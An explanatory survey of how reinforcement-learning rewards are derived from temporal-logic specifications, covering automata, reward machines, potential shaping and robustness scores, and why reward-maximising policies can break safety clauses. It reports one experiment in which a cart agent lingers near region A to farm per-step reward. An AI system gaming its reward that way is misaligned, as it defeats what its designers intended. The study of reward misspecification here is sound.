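# Reward functions from temporal-logic specifications in reinforcement learning, and how compositional methods handle safety clauses

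## What does a temporal-logic specification say, and what does a reward do?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward. This is easy enough for a task like keeping a pole upright, but much harder when the task has several stages and a prohibition that applies throughout. With temporal logic, a family of logics for describing the order of events in time, the designer can instead write the task as a formula, and a program derives the reward from it.

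A robot might have to reach region q and then region p while keeping out of region O, as when a quadcopter flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p without hitting a building. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) uses this task, with a fuel limit added, to show how much work it takes to write a reward by hand. The person writing it has to combine reaching q, reaching p and staying out of O into one number, extend the robot's state with a record of whether it has been to q, and perhaps add partial credit for getting closer. A temporal-logic formula for the task fits on one line, but a formula and a reward are different kinds of mathematical object, and converting one into the other takes some care.

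### The environment and the reward

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, the state could be its position and remaining fuel, and the action could be a velocity.

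The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), it has only a simulator or the real robot, with one function that resets the system to the start and another that carries out an action and returns the resulting state.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a run τ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … and a reward r_t at each step t. The discounted return of the run is

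$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 0.37. The value function is the average discounted return of a policy from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

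The standard goal in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest average return over the starting states. Some work sums rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) does this, and its policies can depend on the time step as well as the state.

### Formulas about runs

A formula about the robot is built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in a state. Here they are q ("the robot is in region q"), p and O. The labelling function L takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions true in it. For instance, Jothimurugan and colleagues count a target as reached when every coordinate of the robot's state is within 1 of the target's, and an obstacle as avoided when the state lies outside a given rectangle.

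According to *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a formula can refer to what happens in the MDP only through labels. If the programmer draws the rectangle for O a little too small, a robot that clips the real obstacle still satisfies the formula.

Applying L to each state in turn converts a run into a sequence of label sets, its trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a language for describing traces. It adds temporal operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

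| Formula | True at step i when |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true at step i or some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true at step i and every later step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |

A run satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The only temporal operators needed are "next" and "until", because the others can be defined from them. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) defines F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when its negation never does. Unlike "until" in everyday English, φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point, so a run fails if φ holds forever but ψ never comes true.

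### Two versions of the robot's task

The robot's task has at least two reasonable translations. The *always form* is

F(q ∧ F p) ∧ G ¬O.

Its left half is true when the robot is in q at some step and in p at that step or later. An extra visit to p beforehand does no harm. Its right half is true when the robot is never in O. The *until form* is

¬O U (q ∧ (¬O U p)).

Here the robot stays out of O until it reaches q, and from there stays out of O until it reaches p.

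Now suppose the robot does the job and then blunders:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | q | none | p | O |

The always form is false for this run. The robot visits q and then p, but it is in O at step 4, so G ¬O is false and so is the conjunction. The until form is true regardless of what happens at step 4. The robot is in q at step 1, reaches p at step 3, and is outside O at steps 1 and 2, so the inner "until" holds at step 1. It is also outside O at step 0, so the outer "until" holds as well.

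So the formula specifies when the safety clause ends, which the English phrase "while avoiding O" leaves open. The until form is enough if the quadcopter lands at p and switches off, but if it keeps flying around the same building, its owner presumably wants the always form. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL formulas, uses both forms. Several of its finite tasks use nested "untils" (such as avoiding green until reaching blue or magenta, then avoiding green until reaching yellow), and its tasks that go on forever use G ¬(…) clauses.

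The difference is easy to overlook in training. If the simulator ends each episode as soon as the robot reaches p after q, and p and O do not overlap, there is no later step where the two forms could disagree. The disagreement appears only when the robot runs for longer.

### Finite and infinite runs

Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, which suits software meant to run indefinitely, but training episodes end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the same formulas on finite runs. There, F φ means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, and G φ means that φ holds at every step through the last. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

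Most of this is harmless, but some formulas change their meaning completely. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, but on a finite run it means only that φ holds at the last step, because every step, including the last, must have a φ at or after it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two rooms infinitely often. Over a finite episode, the formula could be true only if the robot finished in both rooms at once. Both forms of the reach-q-then-p task make sense on either kind of run, although on a finite run G ¬O does not constrain what the robot does after the episode ends.

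### Safety and liveness

A safety property, roughly, is that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually does. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives exact versions. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that already violates it, so that one can point to the step where things went wrong. G ¬O qualifies: the step is the robot's first in O. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, can still continue into a run that satisfies it. F p qualifies, since the robot may yet get to p. (The definition abstracts from the physics. A robot with a flat battery still counts as having p ahead of it.)

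Every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, a result Lamport credits to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. The always form writes the two parts as separate clauses, while the until form combines them in a single operator. Entering O before the job is done is the only way to break the until formula at an identifiable step, but the formula also fails if the robot never finishes the job.

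A reward designer needs to know when the outcome becomes certain. Once the robot has visited q and then p without touching O, the until form is true however the run continues. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses the term "good prefix" for a finite beginning that settles a formula as true. If every run that satisfies a formula has a good prefix, the formula belongs to the co-safety or "guarantee" class. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives a rule for writing such formulas, which allows F, U and X, excludes G, and permits "not" only in front of atomic propositions. The until form follows this rule, but the always form does not. On an infinite run, no finite stretch of good behaviour can establish the always form, because the robot might still enter O later. A reward for completing the until form can therefore be given at a definite step,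 while a reward for satisfying the always form can be given only when the episode ends.

### One verdict against many numbers

Jothimurugan and colleagues define a specification as a function that maps a whole run to true or false. A standard reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers.

When rewards are added together, a robot can make up for violating one clause by satisfying another, but a formula that joins the clauses with "and" requires it to satisfy both. If a robot earns 10 points for reaching p after q and loses 5 for each step in O, it finishes with 5 points when it cuts through O for one step on its way, and 0 when it stays where it is. The reward therefore favors the first run, although both runs fail the formula and the formula does not rank one failure above the other.

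The other difficulty is that a policy may need memory. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells, with q on the left, p on the right and an empty cell m between them. It starts in m, must visit q and then p, and can only move to a neighbouring cell. In m, the correct move is left if the robot has not yet been to q, and right if it has. A policy that depends only on the current cell can't distinguish these two situations. If it always moves the robot left from m, the robot never reaches p, and if it always moves it right, the robot never reaches q.

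Randomizing the policy helps only a little. Suppose the episode allows three moves, just enough for the route m, q, m, p, and the policy goes left from m with probability x. It then succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most one quarter. A policy that remembers the visit to q succeeds every time. In this small example, a clock could replace that memory, because the robot should go left at step 0 and right at step 2. But if moves sometimes fail, the robot can no longer tell from the time whether it has been to q.

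No choice of reward values can fix this while the reward depends only on the current step and the agent collects discounted reward without a deadline. By a standard theorem, an MDP with finitely many states and actions then has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In the corridor, no such policy completes the task. So for any choice of r(s, a, s′), some policy that never completes the task earns at least as much as any policy that does.

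*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) presents other tasks, besides the corridor, that no reward of the form r(s), r(s, a) or r(s, a, s′) can express. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the same obstacle for an agent that works from images. The current image shows which item the agent is on, but not which items it has already visited.

Adding the missing history to the state solves this problem. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) already treats this idea as well known. In the corridor, one extra bit that records whether the robot has been to q is enough. It splits m into two states, one where the robot should go left and one where it should go right, so the designer can use a plain reward for entering p while the bit is on. The full task also needs a record of whether the robot has entered O. Designers can add such records by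 hand or have a program build them from the formula as an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress.

### Satisfaction probability

In an uncertain environment the same policy will satisfy the formula on some runs and fail on others. The natural quantity to maximise is therefore the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the specification φ. Cloete and colleagues define it as an average: give each run τ a score I(τ) of 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, and take the expected score when π chooses the actions. In symbols,

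$$P_{\varphi}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[I(\tau)].$$ Alur and colleagues put this on the same footing as the return: each is a function that assigns one number to every policy, and learning is the search for a policy that makes the number large. But they are different functions. Arriving at p after ten steps or after ten thousand makes no difference to the satisfaction probability, for example, while a discounted reward for arriving shrinks with every step of delay.

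Satisfaction probability also counts all failures equally. Suppose one policy takes a short route beside O and enters it on 5 per cent of runs, but otherwise always finishes. Another takes a long detour, never touches O, and runs out of time on 10 per cent of runs. The short route has the higher satisfaction probability, 0.95 against 0.90, but its violation rate, the share of runs that break the safety clause, is 5 per cent, while the detour's is zero. A designer who considers a collision worse than a late arrival has to look at both measures.

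## How is a formula turned into a reward?

A program that derives a reward from a formula has to record what the robot has already done and replace a single true or false with numbers. One main approach builds an automaton that tracks the formula and rewards the robot for bringing the automaton into the right state. The other measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks the formula and uses that measurement as the reward. Only the automaton also serves as the robot's memory, and several recent methods try to get the benefits of both approaches.

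### Building the automaton

Take the until form of the robot's task, ¬O U (q ∧ (¬O U p)), and suppose that the three regions do not overlap and that the robot starts outside all of them. One way to build the automaton is to rewrite the formula after each step so that it describes only what remains to be done. The rewriting relies on a simple fact: φ U ψ holds now exactly when ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. While the robot is in none of the regions, the whole formula remains. Once it enters q, only ¬O U p remains. If it then enters p, the formula has come true, and if it enters O first, the formula has become false for good. Nothing else can remain, so the automaton needs four states:

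| State | What remains | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀, nothing reached | ¬O U (q ∧ (¬O U p)) | u₁ on entering q; violated on entering O; otherwise u₀ |
| u₁, q reached | ¬O U p | done on entering p; violated on entering O; otherwise u₁ |
| done | true | done |
| violated | false | violated |

If the robot visits p before q, the automaton stays in u₀. For the always form, F(q ∧ F p) ∧ G ¬O, the same four states are enough if we add a transition from "done" to "violated" for when the robot enters O. "Done" then means only that the run satisfies the formula so far.

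### The product MDP and its reward

During training, the environment and the automaton run side by side. A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a, the environment moves to s′ as before, and the automaton makes the move that the labels of s′ call for. If δ stands for the table above, then

$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

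The reward is 1 for the step that enters "done" and 0 for every other step. In the three-cell corridor, the automaton's state serves as the extra bit, so the middle cell m splits into the states (m, u₀) and (m, u₁). The reward arrives on the third move, so with γ = 0.9 the starting state has value 0.9² = 0.81.

Without discounting, the average return equals the satisfaction probability. Discounting breaks this equality and can change which policy comes out best.

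This reward contains no penalty for entering O. The safety clause works because the "violated" state has no exit, so a robot that enters O loses any reward it could still have earned. The shortcut through O, which earned 5 points when the reward added bonuses and penalties together, earns nothing here. But a robot with little chance of reaching p has little to lose by entering O, and a policy that drives straight into O earns the same 0 as one that stands still. A designer who wants the collision to score lower has to add something to the reward that isn't in the formula.

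Under the always form, the program must give the reward at the end of the episode, when it can check that the automaton is still in "done". *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a simpler construction that outputs 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, meaning that the run so far satisfies the formula. For the always form, this rewards every step spent in "done". In a 20-step episode, a robot that finishes at step 5 and enters O at step 20 receives 15, while one that finishes at step 15 and stays out of O receives 6.

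### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) turn this kind of automaton into a general tool for writing rewards. A simple reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of terminal states, and two functions. Given the current machine state and the set of true propositions, one function returns the next machine state and the other returns a numerical reward. In the full version, each machine state has its own reward function of s, a and s′, so a designer could reward speed on the way to q and fuel economy on the way to p.

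The standard example for reward machines is an office robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The reward machine starts in one state, moves to another when the robot has coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. Apart from the names, this is the same automaton as the one for q, p and O.

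Any ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. With more states, the reward can also depend on the history, but only on what a finite number of states can record. For example, a machine can give a reward for the third visit to q, but it can't give a reward that keeps growing with the number of visits, because it would need a new state for each count.

The designer can also use the machine to speed up learning. Suppose the robot drives through p while the machine is still in u₀. Ordinary learning records only that p was useless at that moment. But the program has the machine, so it can also work out that the same movement in u₁ would have led to "done" and a reward of 1. After every step, Toro Icarte and colleagues add one such experience for each machine state to the training data, so a single collision provides data about O for both u₀ and u₁. They prove that tabular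 Q-learning, which stores one estimated value for each state and action, still converges to an optimal policy with these additions.

Another method trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Learning can be fast, but it may settle on a worse solution. For example, the policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee station, even if another station would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

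### Credit for partial progress

When the only reward comes at "done", an untrained robot may wander for a long time before it earns anything. A designer might add a bonus of 0.5 for reaching q, but then a run that reaches q and goes on to hit O also earns something, and the best policy may change. Potential-based shaping gives early credit without this side effect. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds

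$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{now})$$

to the reward of each step. (This F is a number, unrelated to the operator "eventually".) Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

Give u₀ a potential of 0, u₁ a potential of 0.5, and both final states a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Moving from u₀ to u₁ earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Each step of waiting in u₁ costs 0.05, because 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Here is a run that waits once in each state and then finishes:

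| Step | Move | Reward plus shaping | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u₀ to u₀ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | u₀ to u₁ | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 2 | u₁ to u₁ | −0.05 | 0.81 | −0.0405 |
| 3 | u₁ to done | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.3645 |

The contributions add up to 0.729, the same as the run earns without shaping. In the discounted sum, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the robot enters O at step 3 instead, that step earns −0.5, which cancels the earlier shaping reward for q, and the total is 0, also the same as without shaping.

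The cancellation requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends. If a time limit ends the episode while the automaton is in u₁, the last potential is not cancelled, and the robot keeps some reward for an unfinished job.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any propositions true. They calculate the value of each machine state and use its negative as the potential. On the running example with γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁, and 0 for both final states. The optimal policies stay the same because the discounted shaping terms add up to 0.9 for every run that reaches a final state. However, entering "violated" from u₁ earns a shaping term of +1, while waiting in u₁ earns 0.1, so early in training a collision looks better than it is.

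### Runs without end

A robot on permanent patrol might have the task G F q ∧ G F p ∧ G ¬O, which means it must visit q and p again and again and never enter O. Such a task never reaches "done", so its automaton needs a different test of success. A Büchi automaton marks some transitions as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the patrol task, the accepting transition could be the one that completes a round of q and p. If the robot enters O, the automaton moves to "violated", which has no accepting transitions.

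Some formulas can't be expressed by a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each state has a single possible move for each set of labels. An example is F G p, which requires the robot to eventually stay in p forever. No finite part of the run is enough to determine whether the robot will leave p again. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can handle such formulas. For F G p, it jumps at some point to a second part, where it is deterministic from then on. The jump amounts to a guess that the robot will never leave p again, and in the product MDP the policy chooses when to make it. A wrong guess can cause a run that satisfies the formula to count as a failure, but it can't cause a run that violates the formula to count as a success.

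Rabin automata are another way to handle these formulas. They have pairs of transition sets, with a bad set and a good set in each pair. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it takes the bad transitions only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed penalising the bad transitions and rewarding the good ones, with a separate reward function for each pair. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows how this approach can fail.

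In their first example, the agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. One neighbouring cell is labelled g₀, the other is labelled g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The agent can rest or move to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. Its task is to settle in g₀ or g₁ without ever entering the forbidden cell, which it can always do by moving once and then resting. But each reward function rewards only one of the two goals. Under the one for g₀, resting in g₁ gives no reward, so the best policy moves on from there and risks landing in the forbidden cell. If both directions are equally likely, the probability x of ending up in g₀ satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x. This gives x = ⅔, so the policy with the highest reward fails the task a third of the time.

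The problem remains even with only one pair, because the specification requires only that accepting transitions keep occurring, while the reward also depends on how often they occur. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50 per cent chance of taking them at every step and a 50 per cent chance of never taking any. With 1 point per accepting transition, the first policy averages 0.1 points a step and the second 0.5, so the reward favours the riskier policy. For the patrol robot, the riskier policy could be a short loop right beside O.

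Their solution uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and gives a reward only once, when the episode ends in success. Each accepting transition ends the episode this way with a small probability 1 − ζ. If this probability is 1 per cent, a run that takes accepting transitions forever is certain to succeed eventually, while a run that takes only ten has about a 10 per cent chance. For ζ close enough to 1, the policy most likely to end in success is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close ζ must be depends on the environment. In one test, a path with many accepting transitions led to a dead end, and Q-learning gave it as high a value as the correct path until ζ was large enough.

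Hahn, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that no direct translation from Rabin automata to rewards works in general unless the agent gets extra memory. In more recent work on Büchi-style rewards, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) maximise average reward in a single unending run, which works better than discounting on their benchmarks. Their method covers "absolute liveness" specifications, which stay satisfied when any finite prefix is added to the run. These include G F q but not G ¬O, because a single visit to O at the beginning would violate it.

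### Scoring a run

The other route uses the measurements behind the propositions. "The robot is in q" usually means that some distance is below a threshold, and the gap between the two shows how deep inside q the robot is, or how far outside. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, build formulas from conditions of the form f(s) < c and compute a robustness score for the whole formula from the inside out:

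| Formula | Score from step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s_t) |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| F φ | the largest score of φ from step t on |
| G φ | the smallest score of φ from step t on |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over steps t′ ≥ t, of the smaller of: the score of ψ at t′, and the lowest score of φ from t up to but not including t′ |

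A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it does not.

Put the robot on a straight track marked in metres. Region q runs from 0 to 2, region p from 5 to 7, and O is everything beyond 8. At position x, the score of q is 1 − |x − 1|, the score of p is 1 − |x − 6|, and the score of ¬O is 8 − x. Here are two runs:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
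|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, position | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | |
| q | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −3.5 | |
| p | −2 | −3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| ¬O | 5 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | |
| Run B, position | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8.5 |
| q | −1 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −6.5 |
| p | −2 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| ¬O | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |

Under the always form, a run's score is the smaller of its scores for F(q ∧ F p) and G ¬O. In run A, q scores highest at step 1, with 0.5, and the best later score for p is also 0.5, so F(q ∧ F p) scores 0.5. The lowest score of ¬O is 2.5, so the run scores 0.5. Run B passes through the exact centre of both regions, so F(q ∧ F p) scores 1, but it overshoots into O by half a metre, so G ¬O scores −0.5 and so does the run. Under the until form, run B would score 1, because the overshoot comes after it has visited both regions.

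Taking the smaller number prevents the robot from making up for a collision by doing well elsewhere. But unlike the formula, the score ranks failures. A robot that stays at position 3 for the whole run never enters O but scores −2 because it remains two metres short of p. Run B goes half a metre into O and scores −0.5, so it ranks as the smaller failure. That ranking comes from the units, and a designer who thinks it is wrong has to rescale the measurements.

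Li, Vasile and Belta call their language truncated linear temporal logic. It applies to finite runs of any length and doesn't require deadlines. In one task, a simulated arm has to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two round obstacles. With d for distances and r for the obstacles' radii, the designer writes

$$F\,G\,(d_g < 0.2) \;\wedge\; G\,(d_{o_1} > r_{o_1} \wedge d_{o_2} > r_{o_2}),$$

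and the program derives the reward

$$\min\Big(\max_{t}\,\min_{t' \ge t}\,(0.2 - d_g^{t'}),\;\; \min_{t}\,(d_{o_1}^{t} - r_{o_1},\; d_{o_2}^{t} - r_{o_2})\Big).$$

Signal temporal logic, an older language with much the same scores, describes signals in continuous time and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, F with the subscript [0,15] means "at some point in the next 15 time units". Li, Vasile and Belta consider these intervals a burden for many robot tasks. A robot putting a beer in the fridge needs to do the steps in the right order, and a designer who has to guess a deadline for each step may choose one the hardware can't meet.

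### Why a score is not a memory

A score gives the learner more information than a single true or false, but it doesn't give the policy a memory. The score depends on the whole run, so the program can compute the final value only when the run ends. Until then, the policy still receives only the position. At position 4 on the track, it can't tell what happened earlier in the run, which is the same problem it had in the middle of the corridor.

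Li, Vasile and Belta give the score as a reward at the end of the episode and train policies that also depend on the time step. The policies use the time step in place of memory, which has the same weakness as in the corridor. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, mention earlier work that instead added the recent history to the state, but object that this scales badly when states and actions are continuous.

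### Smoother scores

Because the score is a minimum over clauses, it has kinks where the lowest-scoring clause changes, which are awkward for gradient-based methods. The score also depends only on the lowest-scoring clause, so a robot that improves on every other clause gets the same reward, which researchers call the shadowing problem.

To remove the kinks, Li, Ma and Belta replace the minimum of several scores x₁, …, xₙ with

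$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. With a small β, the sign is no longer reliable. If two clauses both score 0.5 and β = 1, the formula gives −0.19, although the run satisfies both.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, go further and give up the guarantee about the sign on purpose. They score an "and" by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for uneven scores:

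$$\frac{\sum_i x_i - d \cdot \mathrm{erf}(\mu d)}{n},$$

where d is the gap between the highest and lowest score, erf is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1, and μ is a setting, 0.3 in their experiments. For the scores 1, 1 and 3 this gives 1.26, and for 1, 1 and 1.5 it gives 1.14, while the minimum is 1 in both cases. They argue that a reward only has to steer learning in the right direction, so it does not matter if zero no longer separates success from failure.

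This is a concession for a safety clause, because Singh and Saha's method also scores G by averaging over time steps. In run B, ¬O scores 5, 7, 4, 2 and −0.5. The minimum, −0.5, shows the collision, but their formula gives about +2 because the four positive scores outweigh the negative one.

This did no visible harm in their tests. They trained six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, and the reward at each step was the score over a short window of recent steps. All six travelled farthest with their scoring. A four-legged robot, for example, covered a distance of 85, against 35 with the ordinary minimum. Five of the tasks had a safety clause, such as not falling over, and the robots kept to it in all 100 test runs on four of them and in 99 on the fifth. But a robot that falls over also stops moving forward, so in most of these tasks staying safe also helps the robot make progress.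 Safety and progress conflict when the shortest way to p leads through O. And once a violation has dropped out of the window, it no longer affects the reward, whereas the automaton's "violated" state is permanent.

### Joining scores and automata

Jothimurugan and colleagues had already combined an automaton with robustness scores in SPECTRL, their specification language. Adalat and Belardinelli instead use what they call quantitative reward monitors. The labelling function returns a degree between 0 and 1 for each proposition, and the monitor keeps running minima and maxima in registers, variables that it updates at every step. It can therefore give a reward at each step instead of only at the end. Its number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

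The designer enters the task as a list of weighted formulas, and the program identifies pure safety formulas by their syntax. Once the robot violates one, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run and blocks the rewards from all the other formulas. This has the same effect as the "violated" state, but it depends on how the designer writes the task. The safety clause must be a separate entry, such as G ¬O, because the until form combines safety and progress in a single operator.

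Adalat and Belardinelli compare their monitors with Boolean ones, which give reward only when the formula is fully satisfied, on 12 standard tasks. Their monitors help most in continuous control. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, average task completion over training rises from 5 per cent with the Boolean monitor to 95 per cent with theirs, and on the ordinary pendulum it rises from 45 to 72 per cent. The two kinds of monitor differ little on grid worlds. On Frozen Lake, where distance to the goal is a poor guide because there are holes in the way, the Boolean monitor is ahead, 62 to 59 per cent.

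The product they define adds the monitor's state to the robot's own, but not the contents of the registers, where the monitor records progress. A designer who wants the policy to depend on whether the robot has visited q would have to add the registers too.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the reward machine and use scores to trigger its transitions. Since the score of an unfinished run is not yet known, they compute a lower and an upper bound on it. For G ¬O on the track, the upper bound drops to −0.5 once the robot is half a metre inside O, and nothing later can raise it. A transition can fire as soon as a bound crosses a threshold. They recommend formulas that cover only a few steps for this purpose, because the bounds on a long formula are uninformative until the episode is nearly over.

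In one experiment, a cart has to balance a pole while it drives to region A and then to region B. A state machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart has reached A, and 10 in B. In some training runs, the cart stayed near A and collected 2 per step, for a total of around 800. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps, and all ten training runs then reached about 3,000. In another test, an agent trained with a state machine had to fetch a key and open a door on a 12-by-12 grid. It earned an average reward of 0.98, against 0.20 for an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner had neither the machine's memory nor its reward for picking up the key, so the result doesn't show how much the machine's rewards contributed.

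The designer still picks the numbers 1, 2 and 10 by hand. When several machines run in parallel, the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards, so a robot could again make up for breaking one clause by doing well on another, unless the machine for the safety clause ends the episode.

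## Does the policy with the highest reward satisfy the formula most often?

The policy with the highest average reward may break the formula far more often than another policy the learner could have chosen. This can happen with both automaton rewards and robustness scores, for different reasons.

### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose the robot has two ways to complete the until form of its task. A shortcut beside O takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot ends up in O. A detour takes 10 steps and always succeeds. The reward for entering "done" is 1, discounted by γ for every step the robot takes. (The formula for the return leaves the first step undiscounted, which divides both results by γ and doesn't change their order.)

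| γ | Shortcut: 0.8 × γ² | Detour: γ¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.784 | 0.904 |

With γ = 0.9, the learner takes the shortcut and accepts a collision on one run in five to save eight steps. The two routes have equal returns when γ⁸ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.9725, and above that the detour has the higher return. The designer can't work out this threshold in advance, because it depends on the lengths and risks of the routes, which the robot has yet to discover. If the detour took 100 steps, the threshold would be about 0.998, and a learner with γ = 0.99 would take the shortcut.

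Discounting has the same effect as giving the robot a probability of 1 − γ of breaking down at each step, which would end the run. With γ = 0.9, the robot has only a 35 per cent chance of completing a ten-step trip. The shortcut is the better choice for a robot that unreliable, but the formula doesn't include breakdowns.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it preserves the optimal policies of the discounted reward, including the wrong ones. Dropping the discount solves the problem for this task. In a finite MDP, a γ close enough to 1 also solves it, but how close depends on the environment.

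### A high average score

Robustness scores can mislead the learner even without discounting. On the straight track, suppose a cautious policy passes through the middle of q and always stops 10 centimetres inside p, so every run scores 0.1. A bolder policy drives further into p. In 60 per cent of its runs it stops near the middle and scores 0.9, and in the rest it slides half a metre into O and scores −0.5. Its average is

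$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.34.$$

The bolder policy has the higher average score, although it violates the formula in 40 per cent of runs and the cautious one never does. A success by a wide margin on one run can offset a collision on another when the scores are averaged.

The designer could reward only the sign of the score, with 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward would then be 2P − 1, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula, so policies with higher average rewards would satisfy the formula more often. But this discards the information about near misses that made the score useful for learning. The conflict doesn't arise if the environment and the policies are deterministic, because each policy then produces a single run, and a policy with the highest score satisfies the formula whenever a positive score is possible.

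### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid the trouble with the shortcut in every environment, even when the task is just to eventually reach p. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities. They call a translation optimality-preserving if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

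An MDP with four states is enough to show the idea of the proof. The robot stands at a fork, with p on the left and a waiting room on the right. Suppose first that going left always reaches p and that the waiting room has no exit. A correct reward must then give going left a higher return than going right, by some margin.

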